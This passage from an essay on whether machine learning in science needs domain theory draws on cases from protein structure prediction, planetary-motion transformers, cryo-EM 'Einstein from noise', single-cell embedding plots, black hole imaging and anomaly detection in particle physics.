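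Andrews argues that researchers draw on theory at every stage of the process, including when they train the model and judge its results. Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to include all domain knowledge and any prior conception of the thing under study. Even treating several experiences as examples of one phenomenon requires a concept of that phenomenon.

Andrews also argues, more briefly, that machine learning requires theory because it involves reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and such reasoning always requires theory. Andrews supports that last premise partly with the no-free-lunch theorems, but those show only that a learner needs an inductive bias, which can be as general as "same as yesterday". If that counts as theory, the argument works but does not contradict Pietsch, who meant theory about the phenomenon. If only theory about the phenomenon counts, the theorems don't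 support the premise. Andrews also cites John Norton's view that every sound induction rests on facts about its particular subject. That would support the claim that induction requires theory about the phenomenon, but it concerns what justifies a prediction, and people can build a program that makes good predictions before they know why it works.

Some of the philosophers Andrews criticises think machine learning lacks theory and that this sets it apart from older methods. Florian Boge contrasts neural networks with computer simulations. A climate simulation starts from a conception of air, heat and water and calculates what the data should look like, whereas a network starts from a conception of the data. Boge therefore expects networks to make predictions without giving scientists an understanding of the mechanisms. Srećković, Berber and Filipović similarly call machine learning "theory-agnostic"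 because it makes no prior assumptions about the mechanism. They argue that it therefore gives scientists no grounds for reading its correlations as causes. Boon agrees that no theory goes into the learning process, and concludes that machine learning will therefore never replace science. Andrews replies that such theory-free machine learning is either a straw man or bad practice, such as using misleading two-dimensional plots in single-cell biology.

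Ratti, Termine and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, take a position between these two. They argue that building a machine-learning model is mostly indifferent to domain theory, even though the finished model still carries some. They count a field's vocabulary and background assumptions as part of its domain theory. A 2024 draft of their paper makes the contrast with a standard model of epidemics:

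dS/dt = −βSI/N, dI/dt = βSI/N − γI, dR/dt = γI.

Here S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infected, R the number who have recovered or died, and N the total. β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and γ is the rate at which they recover or die. No term moves people from I back to S, because the modellers assume that recovered people are immune. The modellers thus take the form of the equations from immunology and use the data only to estimate β and γ.

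Somebody could build a neural network to forecast the same epidemic without using immunology. Engineers often choose a recurrent network, which processes a series one step at a time, whether the series records energy prices or brain signals, and the training procedure is the same for both. Ratti and colleagues call such modeling steps theory-indifferent, meaning that domain theory may help with them but isn't necessary.

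Domain theory can still enter through the data, an effect called theory-infection. The curators of a biological database, for instance, classify its entries in terms that biologists use. Older programs for detecting psychiatric disorders from brain scans used measures such as the thickness of the cortex, which researchers picked because they already linked it to certain disorders. Newer networks work directly from the pixels and form their own measures, but the diagnoses used to train them still come from psychiatry.

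Much of the dispute arises because writers have different steps in mind. Andrews puts Boon among those who consider machine learning free of theory, but an August 2025 draft by Ratti and his co-authors lists her among those who consider theory inevitable. Both readings have some basis, because Boon says that the learning process uses no theory but that the research around it needs knowledge at every step. Pietsch, Andrews and Ratti's group all accept that people need domain theory to pose the question or to make scientific use of the answer. They disagree about the stage in between, when engineers design and train the model. Experiments can test the claim that engineers can design and train an accurate model without domain theory.

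### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape can take months or years, so biologists had long wanted to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, an international test of such predictions. Its typical error in placing the backbone of the chain was about 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

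Andrews uses AlphaFold 2 as the main example of a system that succeeds by using theory. It first finds related protein sequences in other species and lines them up. If a change at one point in the chain tends to go with a change at a distant point, the two points probably touch in the folded protein. This inference relies on evolutionary theory, since it assumes that related proteins have kept roughly the same shape while their sequences changed. AlphaFold 2 can also use the measured structures of similar proteins as templates.

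AlphaFold's designers also built geometry into the network. One component keeps track of the relations between pairs of amino acids, and another gives equivalent results however the protein is turned in space. During the last phase of training, they added a penalty for predictions that broke the known geometry of the bonds between amino acids. Ratti's group treat AlphaFold as a prominent example of domain theory in model-building. It doesn't refute their claim, which is only that such theory isn't necessary.

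AlphaFold 2's success shows that these components worked together, but not how much each contributed. When DeepMind's researchers removed them one at a time, leaving out the templates made little difference. Replacing the component that handles rotation also reduced accuracy only slightly, but the loss was much larger when they also stopped the network from refining its answer in several rounds. The related sequences mattered more, and accuracy fell steeply for proteins with fewer than about 30 of them.

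Later systems dropped more of the built-in theory. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, starts from a random cloud of atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible structure. Apple's SimpleFold (2025) goes further, using an ordinary transformer with almost no protein-specific components.

| Built-in knowledge | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | SimpleFold |
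|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned sequences of related proteins | Yes | Yes, with much less processing | No, but uses a model trained on protein sequences |
| Known structures as templates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network designed to handle rotation | Yes | No, trains on rotated copies | No, trains on rotated copies |
| Penalties for distorted bonds | Yes | Mostly dropped | No |

AlphaFold 3 was at least as accurate overall as its predecessor, scoring one or two points higher out of 100 on single proteins, and it could also handle DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. It placed about 76% of the small molecules in one set of 428 test cases within 2 ångströms of their measured position. It did better than Vina, a standard program that uses an energy formula inspired by physics, even though Vina received the protein's measured structure and AlphaFold 3 did not. But in about 4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions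 on this test, the atoms around a point had the wrong handedness, a mirror-image error that would make a chemist reject the structure at once.

SimpleFold was somewhat less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Accuracy is usually measured by the TM-score, which is 1 when a prediction perfectly matches the measured structure. On CAMEO22, a test set of recently published proteins, the largest version of SimpleFold averaged about 0.84 and AlphaFold 2 about 0.86. On the harder CASP14 proteins, the averages were about 0.72 and 0.85. So a mostly general-purpose network can get close to AlphaFold 2 on many proteins, but AlphaFold 2's built-in knowledge still mattered for the difficult ones.

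Richard Sutton, who also co-wrote the essay on learning from experience, had predicted a trend of this kind in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI, researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, gained something in the short run, and then lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. In chess and Go, programs based on large-scale search and learning beat those based on human strategy, and much the same happened in speech recognition. Sutton granted that image-recognition networks still have some built-in structure, such as applying the same filter to every part of a picture, but they rely on far less human knowledge than earlier vision programs.

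AlphaFold 3 fits this pattern well, since its designers removed much of the special geometry and got a more capable system. SimpleFold fits it less well. It is less accurate on hard proteins, and it also relies indirectly on built-in knowledge. Experimenters have measured only a little over 200,000 protein structures, so Apple's researchers added about nine million predicted by earlier systems, including AlphaFold 2. The knowledge that DeepMind built into AlphaFold 2 therefore reached SimpleFold through its training data. SimpleFold also uses a language model trained on millions of protein sequences, which contain much of the same evolutionary information as the aligned sequences it leaves out. Sutton may be right that general methods win eventually, but in this case the general method depended on a specialised one.

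The measured structures depend on theory too. Most come from X-ray crystallography, which gives a blurred map of where a crystal's electrons are. Crystallographers fit a model of the protein to that map, using software that keeps bond lengths and angles close to values chemists already know. A network trained on the results can therefore learn normal bond lengths even if its training doesn't penalize abnormal ones. This matters little when two biologists disagree about what an enzyme does, because both accept the same chemistry. But the network's predictions can't serve as independent evidence for that chemistry, and if a protein had an unusual bond, the network might well predict a normal one.

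Protein structure prediction therefore supports Ratti and colleagues on model design, since engineers have removed much of the domain theory without great loss. It also supports Andrews on the data. It can't show whether a network that predicts well has found the mechanism, because these systems predict the folded shape and not the process of folding. Planetary motion is a better test, because physicists know the mechanism exactly.

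### Planetary motion

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them well. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for falling apples and the tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a learning system that predicts as well as Kepler did would also find an explanation like Newton's. They focused on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, because people often hope that such models will learn the principles behind their data.

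They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each series. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

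To find out what lay behind this accuracy, Vafa and colleagues tested how the network generalised from a few examples of a new quantity. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they will move. The researchers made 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples of an invented quantity that depended only on those properties. They trained a separate copy of the network on each set and recorded its predictions for other orbits. For comparison, they trained a simple model, called an oracle, that received the masses, positions and velocities directly. If the network had an inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics, it would give two orbits similar predictions whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often gave similar predictions for orbits with very different properties, and different predictions for orbits that were nearly the same.

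They also trained the network to predict the force on a planet. After learning from 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. In each formula, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them.

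| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The formulas should not be read as laws stored in the network, because the search had to build each one from a short list of operations that included sines and cosines, and it would return a formula even for predictions with no simple rule behind them. But the same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the oracle's predictions, so it could have found the law if the network had been following it.

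A small planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass, but the force on it depends on its mass, so the test could be considered unfair. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true force values from every orbit in the test. Only the distance changed along each orbit, but the network still did not recover the law. They got a similar result after training a new network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses.

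Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then had it reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong place, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. The network had apparently kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting legal moves and lost others. Similarly, a network that only has to predict a planet's next position does not need to represent the force.

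Vafa and colleagues also gave part of the force data to three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of their predictions were poor, although the models had learned from a lot of text about physics. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the transformer's failure to missing inductive biases. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, whose representations started out random, so nothing in the untrained network indicated which positions were close together. Even after training, the best linear prediction of a planet's position from these representations accounted for only 86% of the variation. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own networks the coordinates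 as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up from one prediction to the next, and sometimes the predicted path sent a planet into the sun, so they added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors.

The third change was to limit how much of the past the network received. By Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends on its present position and velocity, and two successive positions are enough to estimate both. If **r** is a position, measured from the star, and Δ*t* the time between observations, then approximately

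**r**(next) = 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) − (Δ*t*)² × *GM* × **r**(now) / *r*³,

where *GM* gives the strength of the star's pull. Liu and colleagues used *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.9801, −0.1987). The formula puts it next at (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). The last term in the formula is the effect of the force, so a network with only two positions to work from has a reason to calculate it.

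Liu and colleagues then searched the networks' internal values for weighted sums that matched particular physical quantities. Such sums accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the force in a network that received two positions, and about 90% in one that received 100. For the quantities that describe an ellipse, such as its length and width, the figures were about 90% and about 99.8%, respectively. The first network represented orbits somewhat as Newton did, in terms of force, and the second somewhat as Kepler did, in terms of ellipses.

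The Keplerian network predicted better than the Newtonian one. It was less sensitive to noise because it could fit an ellipse to many points, while the Newtonian network relied on two. Anyone who chose between them by their accuracy on these orbits would have picked the one without the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike the training data, where the path may not be an ellipse.

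The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* describes the three changes as general principles that contain little direct knowledge of the laws to be discovered. This is fair for the first two, since treating neighbouring points as similar and tolerating small errors are useful in most sciences. The third is also general if it means only that recent events matter most. But Liu and colleagues chose exactly two positions because they knew that Newton's law has this form. An astronomer in 1600 would not have known this, and might have chosen 100 positions because they gave better forecasts.

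The simplified data also helped, because every star had the same pull and the network could learn a single value for its strength. If the strength varied from star to star, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' simulations, two positions would give the planet's velocity but not how sharply its path was bending, so the network would need at least a third position. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the earlier test of how the network adapts to new quantities. Their method shows that force is present in the network's internal values, but a researcher has to know about force to look for it, and the network does not produce an equation.

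Building more domain theory into a network can make it possible to recover the equation for gravity. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network, trained it on orbits, and recovered his law of gravitation from it. The network had to learn only how the force depends on mass and distance.

The case of planetary motion therefore supports Ratti and colleagues' claim about accurate prediction, since the original transformer predicted very well with no physics in its design. It also gives Boge some support, because nobody could have learned about gravity from that transformer. But Liu and colleagues' networks show that machine learning need not have this limitation, since a modest change in design produced a network that represents the mechanism. Theory also entered both groups' data, because all the orbits were simulated using Newton's laws.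 Kepler, by contrast, worked from Tycho Brahe's observations of the real sky, made decades before Newton was born.

### Networks that choose their own variables

In these experiments, people decided what to measure. Some researchers have instead asked whether a network could find the right physical quantities by itself. Iten and colleagues (2020) gave a network the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from the earth, and trained it to predict later directions. The network had to compress its input into two numbers, which turned out to be combinations of the angular positions of the earth and Mars as seen from the sun. *Nature* reported the result under a headline about an "AI Copernicus".

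This is largely because the researchers required the two stored numbers to change by a constant amount at each time step. Seen from the sun, planets on roughly circular orbits move at a nearly steady rate, whereas Mars seen from the earth sometimes slows down and reverses. The requirement therefore favoured the angles Copernicus would have used.

However, the network's two numbers do not favour Copernicus over Tycho Brahe. In Tycho's system, the sun circles the earth and Mars circles the sun, so the two natural angles are the direction of the sun from the earth and that of Mars from the sun. The first always differs by 180 degrees from the Copernican angle, the direction of the earth from the sun, and the second is the same in both systems. The numbers are therefore neutral between the two systems, even though they rest on a strong assumption about steady motion.

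A more recent program, AI-Newton (2025), works on a larger scale. Fang and colleagues gave it simulated data from 46 mechanics experiments, without the concepts of mass, force or energy. It proposed its own quantities, kept those that led to simpler and more general laws, and arrived at Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. Its designers still had to decide which kinds of concept it could propose and how to measure generality, and they tested it on a part of physics they already understood.

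Chen and colleagues (2022) gave their program less guidance about what a good variable looks like. It watched videos of moving objects, learned to predict the next frames, and estimated how many numbers it needed to describe each scene. For a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, physicists use two angles and two rates of rotation. The program estimated about 4.7, close to the correct four. It also estimated eight for an inflatable dancing figure and 24 for a fire, neither of which has an agreed list of variables.

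The variables were harder to interpret. Two of those for the double pendulum roughly matched the angles of its arms, but the researchers could not match the others to any speed, energy or combination they tried. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones each time. Each set could predict the pendulum's motion, and the videos alone gave no reason to prefer any of them. If two laboratories each adopted the variables from their own run, they could compare results only by translating one set into the other or going back to the video.

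## What happens when an algorithm produces the observation?

If two laboratories' programs describe the same pendulum with different variables, the researchers can check the video. Checking the raw data helps less in sciences where the data mean little to a person until an algorithm turns them into a picture. Biologists, for example, work out a molecule's shape from thousands of images that are almost entirely noise, and astronomers have made pictures of black holes from scattered radio measurements. The algorithm's assumptions can then become part of the observation, and people who see only the finished picture may not be able to tell which parts came from the data.

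### A pattern made from noise

Suppose each image has only two pixels, and each pixel's brightness is pure noise, drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher wrongly believes that every image shows an object, bright on one side and dark on the other, which may face either way. To line the objects up, the researcher chooses a template that is bright on the left, flips every image whose right pixel is brighter, and averages all the images.

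If the first three images are (0.3, −1.1), (−0.4, 0.9) and (−1.5, −0.2), the first stays as it is and the others become (0.9, −0.4) and (−0.2, −1.5). The average is (0.33, −1.00), which looks like the template. The resemblance comes from the flipping, which always puts the larger of two random draws on the left and the smaller on the right. The larger of two numbers is their midpoint plus half the gap between them. On average, the midpoint is 0 and the gap is 2/√π, about 1.13, so the left pixel tends to +0.56 and the right to −0.56. Without the flipping, both would tend to 0. With a template that was bright on the right, the same images would have produced the opposite pattern.

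Collecting more images makes the mistake more convincing. With 100 images, the left pixel's average typically falls within about 0.08 of 0.56, and with 10,000 it falls within about 0.008. Discarding the images that are brighter on the right, instead of flipping them, leads to the same average for each pixel, so an experimenter who kept only the images that looked correct would make the same mistake.

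Microscopists face a version of this problem in electron cryomicroscopy, which photographs frozen molecules with a beam of electrons. The beam has to be weak to limit damage to the molecules, so each image is very noisy. The molecules' positions and orientations are also unknown. Microscopists often move each image to where it best fits a template, then average the results. If the images are pure noise and the template is a portrait of Albert Einstein, the average looks like Einstein. Researchers call this effect "Einstein from noise".

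Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, explained why the face appears. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a phase, which is the position of its crests. The phases largely determine where edges and outlines fall. Balanov and his co-authors proved that if the noise follows a bell curve and is independent between pixels, the phases of the average converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error inversely proportional to the number of images. The strengths need not match, so the average resembles the portrait but does not match it exactly. In very large images, under some further conditions, the strengths match too, apart from an overall scale. Other kinds of noise can prevent the phases from converging, but the average still correlates positively with the template.

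Microscopists usually repeat the process, using each average as the next template. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to many rounds. Repetition cannot help in the two-pixel example because the first average is bright on the left, so using it as the template would flip the same images as before.

A real but faint object hardly changes the outcome either. If the object adds 0.1 to the brightness of one pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the other, the two-pixel average tends to 0.570 instead of 0.564. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, proved a similar result for sets of points that rotate in space, including cases where the observer sees only flat projections, which is closer to what a microscope records. In most of the cases they studied, a weak signal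 changes the average only in proportion to the square of its strength. Their model is still much simpler than real microscopy because it assumes the observer knows which point is which. The problem goes away when the signal is strong. If the object adds and subtracts 3 instead of 0.1, the two-pixel average tends to 3.0, which is correct. Brewer and Lambert found the same pattern in human observers.

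The effect was central to a dispute that began in 2013, when the journal *PNAS* published the three-dimensional structure of a molecule from HIV. In four further papers in the journal, researchers debated whether the images contained the molecule or only noise. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, proposed a test for false detail. The microscopist replaces the finest detail in the images with noise and repeats the whole analysis. Any fine detail in the new result must come from the procedure. Wood and Chadwick had tested human observers in the same way, by giving them nothing to see. Chen and colleagues noted that microscopists had been reluctant to use the main methods of avoiding false detail because they made pictures look less sharp.

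### Maps of cells

Single-cell biologists have a similar argument about plots that almost all of them use. They can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, so each cell is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Programs such as t-SNE and UMAP draw each cell as a dot on a flat page and are designed to keep similar cells close together. Biologists often read the resulting islands of dots as cell types and the bridges between islands as stages of development. Andrews had these plots in mind as an example of bad practice.

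Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, ran the programs on data from mouse brains, mouse embryos and cultured stem cells, among others. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data and again on the plot. On average, the cells on both lists made up less than 30% of all the cells on either, so the two lists shared roughly 14 or fewer of their 30 neighbours. Some distortion is unavoidable, because a plot would need at least 1,842 dimensions to keep all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20%.

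Chari and Pachter also tested conclusions that biologists draw from the plots. They merged pancreas cells from two laboratory methods, using two different programs. In the full data, both programs had mixed the two sets of cells about equally well. On the UMAP plots, one program appeared to have mixed them thoroughly and the other hardly at all, so a biologist choosing between the programs by eye would have been misled. In another test, they fitted UMAP to real cells and then used it to place points scattered evenly through the space. The plotted points had a structure resembling that of the cells. This is close to Einstein from noise, with the real cells as the template.

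In their best-known test, they trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while keeping the distances between cells as accurate as possible. By their two measures, based on distances within and between cell types, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as t-SNE and UMAP plots. They concluded that the shapes in ordinary plots are arbitrary too.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion. Biologists mostly use the plots to find groups, and t-SNE and UMAP were never designed to preserve distances. Lause and his co-authors therefore checked how well they could predict a cell's type from its nearest neighbours on the plot. The predictions were correct more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% of the time for the elephant and for principal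 component analysis, an older method that preserved distances best. The cell-type labels came from grouping the same data, which could have favoured plots that show groups, so they repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose types they knew and got the same result.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. Lause and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP kept fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours. If two lists of ten share four cells, they contain sixteen different cells between them, and the shared four are a quarter of those, which is consistent with Chari and Pachter's figure. A cell's neighbours on the plot are usually of the right type, but most are not its nearest neighbours in the data. Lause and colleagues also agreed that nobody should take measurements from the plots or trust them blindly. Their reply addressed only the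 elephant, not the tests on merged data and evenly scattered points.

The plots have a more specific weakness, which Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, traced to the formula t-SNE uses. The program turns the distance *d* between two cells into a similarity by calculating

exp(−*d*²/2σ²)

and dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the other cells, where σ sets how far the program looks for neighbours. Adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by exp(−*C*/2σ²), which cancels. The plot therefore stays the same.

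Suppose cells in the same group are 1 unit apart and cells in different groups are 3 units apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, makes the distances about 31.64 and 31.76. Cells in different groups were three times as far apart as cells in the same group, and are now only 0.4% further apart, but t-SNE can draw the same two clusters for both data sets. Bergam and colleagues did this with real data on 2,638 blood cells. Their altered version had much weaker groups but kept the order of each cell's neighbours, and it produced essentially the same plot. A t-SNE plot can therefore give good evidence about which cells are more alike but be no help to biologists who disagree about whether two cell types are sharply distinct or barely different.

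Defenders of the plots recommend them as a source of ideas to test by other means. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, compare the plots to microscopes and telescopes, and report that plots have helped them find mislabelled samples, duplicates and, in a collection of abstracts, clusters of retracted papers. They admit that a visual impression can be wrong and hard to give up. The comparison with instruments is fair as long as users learn which features the method itself produces, as anatomists had to learn which features came from their stains. Some software now helps with this, such as the package described in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, which is meant to show users how a plot distorts distances.

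### Pictures of black holes

Microscopists have too much noise, but astronomers photographing a black hole also have too few measurements. The Event Horizon Telescope is a group of radio telescopes on several continents that observe together. Each pair of telescopes measures how strongly the source contains stripes of a particular width and direction. A telescope as wide as the earth would measure all the stripes down to a certain width, and an algorithm could turn them into a picture. But the 2017 observations of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used only five locations, according to *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022). Five locations make ten pairs, and although each pair measures more stripes as the earth turns, most are still missing.

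Suppose astronomers are imaging a row of four pixels and know only that the total brightness is 10 and that the left half is as bright as the right. The row could be (5, 0, 0, 5), a slice through a ring, or (0, 5, 5, 0), a slice through a solid blob, or an even (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5). All three fit perfectly. As with the counts of seals and shadows, the data do not identify the answer, and repeating the same two measurements would not help. An algorithm built to favor smooth images would choose the even row. Measuring one more quantity, the outer pixels minus the inner ones, would distinguish the three.

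Doboszewski and Elder (2026) explain in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that the real data likewise fit a large number of very different images, so astronomers have to build in assumptions about properties such as smoothness or shape. The Event Horizon Telescope's astronomers knew this and took precautions, described in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019). Before the observations, they held "imaging challenges" in which people reconstructed pictures from synthetic data and compared them with the true images. For M87, they split into four teams that could not discuss their pictures, or even which data seemed unreliable. Two teams mainly used methods that search for an image that fits the data and meets conditions such as smoothness. The other two mainly used an older method, CLEAN, which builds up an image from points of light. All four found a ring with a dark centre.

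Using separate teams helps keep astronomers from copying each other's expectations, but it protects less against an assumption that every team shares. The teams had more in common the second time, when five of them worked on Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. *First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that their members already knew about problems in the data from earlier work.

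Starting in 2022, the astrophysicist Junichiro Makino and his collaborators challenged the picture of the black hole in M87. According to 李's report in a Chinese science newspaper, *标志性首张黑洞照片经得起检验* (2026), they used one of the Event Horizon Telescope's own techniques with slightly different assumptions and got a blob of radio emission instead of a ring. In November 2026, the astrophysicist Samuel Lai and his colleagues published a new analysis in *Nature*, *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87*, which covers observations from 2017, 2018 and 2021.

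The first difference is that it uses only combinations of measurements in which each telescope's own errors cancel. Suppose telescopes A, B and C add unknown errors *a*, *b* and *c* to the timing of the waves they receive. The comparison of A with B is then off by *a* − *b*, that of B with C by *b* − *c*, and that of C with A by *c* − *a*. These errors add up to zero, so they don't affect the sum of the three comparisons. The second difference is that the prior, which the analysis uses to choose among the images that fit, comes from a neural network trained on pictures unrelated to astronomy.

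This produced a ring again. Everyday pictures also have regularities that a network can learn, so the result does not come from the data alone, but none of those regularities is a theory of black holes. Nithianandan Thyagarajan, one of Lai's co-authors, said that different priors lead to slightly different pictures but that the ring remains. Makino is not convinced, because the bright spots around the ring move when the reconstruction method changes, which he thinks is hard to explain if both methods are sound. This is a strong objection to interpreting the spots but a weaker one to the ring, which several methods with different assumptions have produced. Defenders of the ring still have to explain why his own method produced a blob.

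PRIMO, an earlier learning system, instead builds in a great deal of physics. Its designers broke a large library of simulated black hole images, calculated from general relativity and the behaviour of hot magnetised gas, into common components. PRIMO then looks for the combination of components that best fits the telescope data. *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023) reports a much thinner ring than the one in the original picture. The designers had a good reason for using simulations, because these predict sudden changes in brightness, so the usual preference for smooth images may be wrong for black holes.

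If the components in the four-pixel example all came from simulated rings, a program like PRIMO would return (5, 0, 0, 5), and the two measurements could never contradict it. PRIMO's designers argue that assuming a ring is safe because methods that did not assume one had already found it. That is reasonable, but because PRIMO assumes a ring, its picture adds little evidence that the ring exists. The picture can help to choose between theories that both predict a ring of this general kind, but it would not fairly test a rival to general relativity that predicted something quite different.

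Other astronomers have used neural networks to estimate a black hole's properties directly, without first making an image. *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope III* (2025) describes networks trained on synthetic observations of simulated black holes. For Sagittarius A*, the networks estimated a spin of about 0.8 to 0.9, on a scale where 0 means no rotation and 1 is the maximum. For the black hole in M87, they estimated a spin between 0.5 and 0.94, with the surrounding gas orbiting in the opposite direction to the spin. The networks also give uncertainty ranges, but these cover only the possibilities in the simulations. If none of the simulations is right, the true spin may lie outside the range, just as the ecologist who ruled out shares above a half could never reach 0.7.

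Doboszewski and Elder think this is a serious concern for Sagittarius A* because astronomers do not fully understand why simulations of it succeed in some respects and fail in others, and a neural network trained on those simulations inherits their failures. When the Event Horizon Telescope published its first results on Sagittarius A* in 2022, none of its simulations matched every observation, and many flickered more than the real source does. Doboszewski and Elder do not object to neural networks for being hard to understand. They think a method can be reliable even if nobody can follow its steps, provided that independent methods can check its results, and they consider the bias in current pictures to be fairly well controlled.

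Other astronomers doubt that anyone can measure these spins yet. Tegan Thomas and her colleagues think it will take a new instrument in space (Tomaswick, 2026, *To Measure a Black Hole's Ultimate Spin*). A star on an extremely close orbit around Sagittarius A* could provide another check. Arogeti (2026), in *Fastest star in the Milky Way feels the rotation of our central*, reports that the black hole is rotating rapidly and that the star could help to measure its spin. Such a measurement would rely on general relativity, as the networks do, but would not need a simulation of the gas.

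### Searches for unexpected events

Particle physicists have the opposite worry, that they will find only what their theories lead them to look for. At the Large Hadron Collider, they usually search for a specific particle that a theory predicts. In anomaly detection, a program instead learns what ordinary collisions look like and flags the odd ones. This comes close to Anderson's idea of letting algorithms look for patterns without a hypothesis, but the method still depends on a choice of what counts as odd.

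One common detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary events, it should copy ordinary events well and strange ones badly, so physicists flag the events it copies badly. *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) tests this on jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions. Most jets come from light quarks and gluons and have a simple structure. Jets from the much heavier top quark are more complicated because a top quark quickly breaks up into several particles.

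An autoencoder trained to copy images of ordinary jets could pick out top jets because it copied them poorly. When it was trained on top jets instead, it still copied ordinary jets better, even when the images had equal numbers of lit pixels, so it did not flag them. Simple images are easy to copy even if the network wasn't trained on anything like them. The detector therefore works only if the new thing is more complicated than the familiar ones, and nobody knows whether undiscovered physics meets that condition.

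Designers can remove this particular bias once they know about it. *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers* (2022) describes a network whose training also penalizes it for copying things unlike its examples. The network could flag top jets among ordinary ones and ordinary jets among top ones, though the two kinds still overlapped somewhat.

An odd event can also be defined as one from a region where events are sparse. Which events count as odd then depends on the variables the physicist uses, even though the definition sounds free of assumptions. Suppose a collision produces particles with speeds between 0 and 1, and the number at each speed rises in proportion to the speed. Their energy, in suitable units, is the square of the speed. The particles are sparsest at the slow end when plotted by speed, evenly spread when plotted by energy, and sparsest at the fast end when plotted by the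 square of the energy.

| Variable | Share of particles in the lowest tenth of the scale | Share in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1% | 19% |
| Energy | 10% | 10% |
| Energy squared | 32% | 5% |

A detector that looks for thinly populated regions would flag the slowest particles in the first case, none in the second, and the fastest in the third, although the particles are the same in all three. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) shows the same effect with simulated collisions, some of which count as anomalous in one set of variables but not in another. More collisions would make each plot more precise but would not show which variable to use, much as more emeralds would not show whether to sort them by "green" or by "grue".

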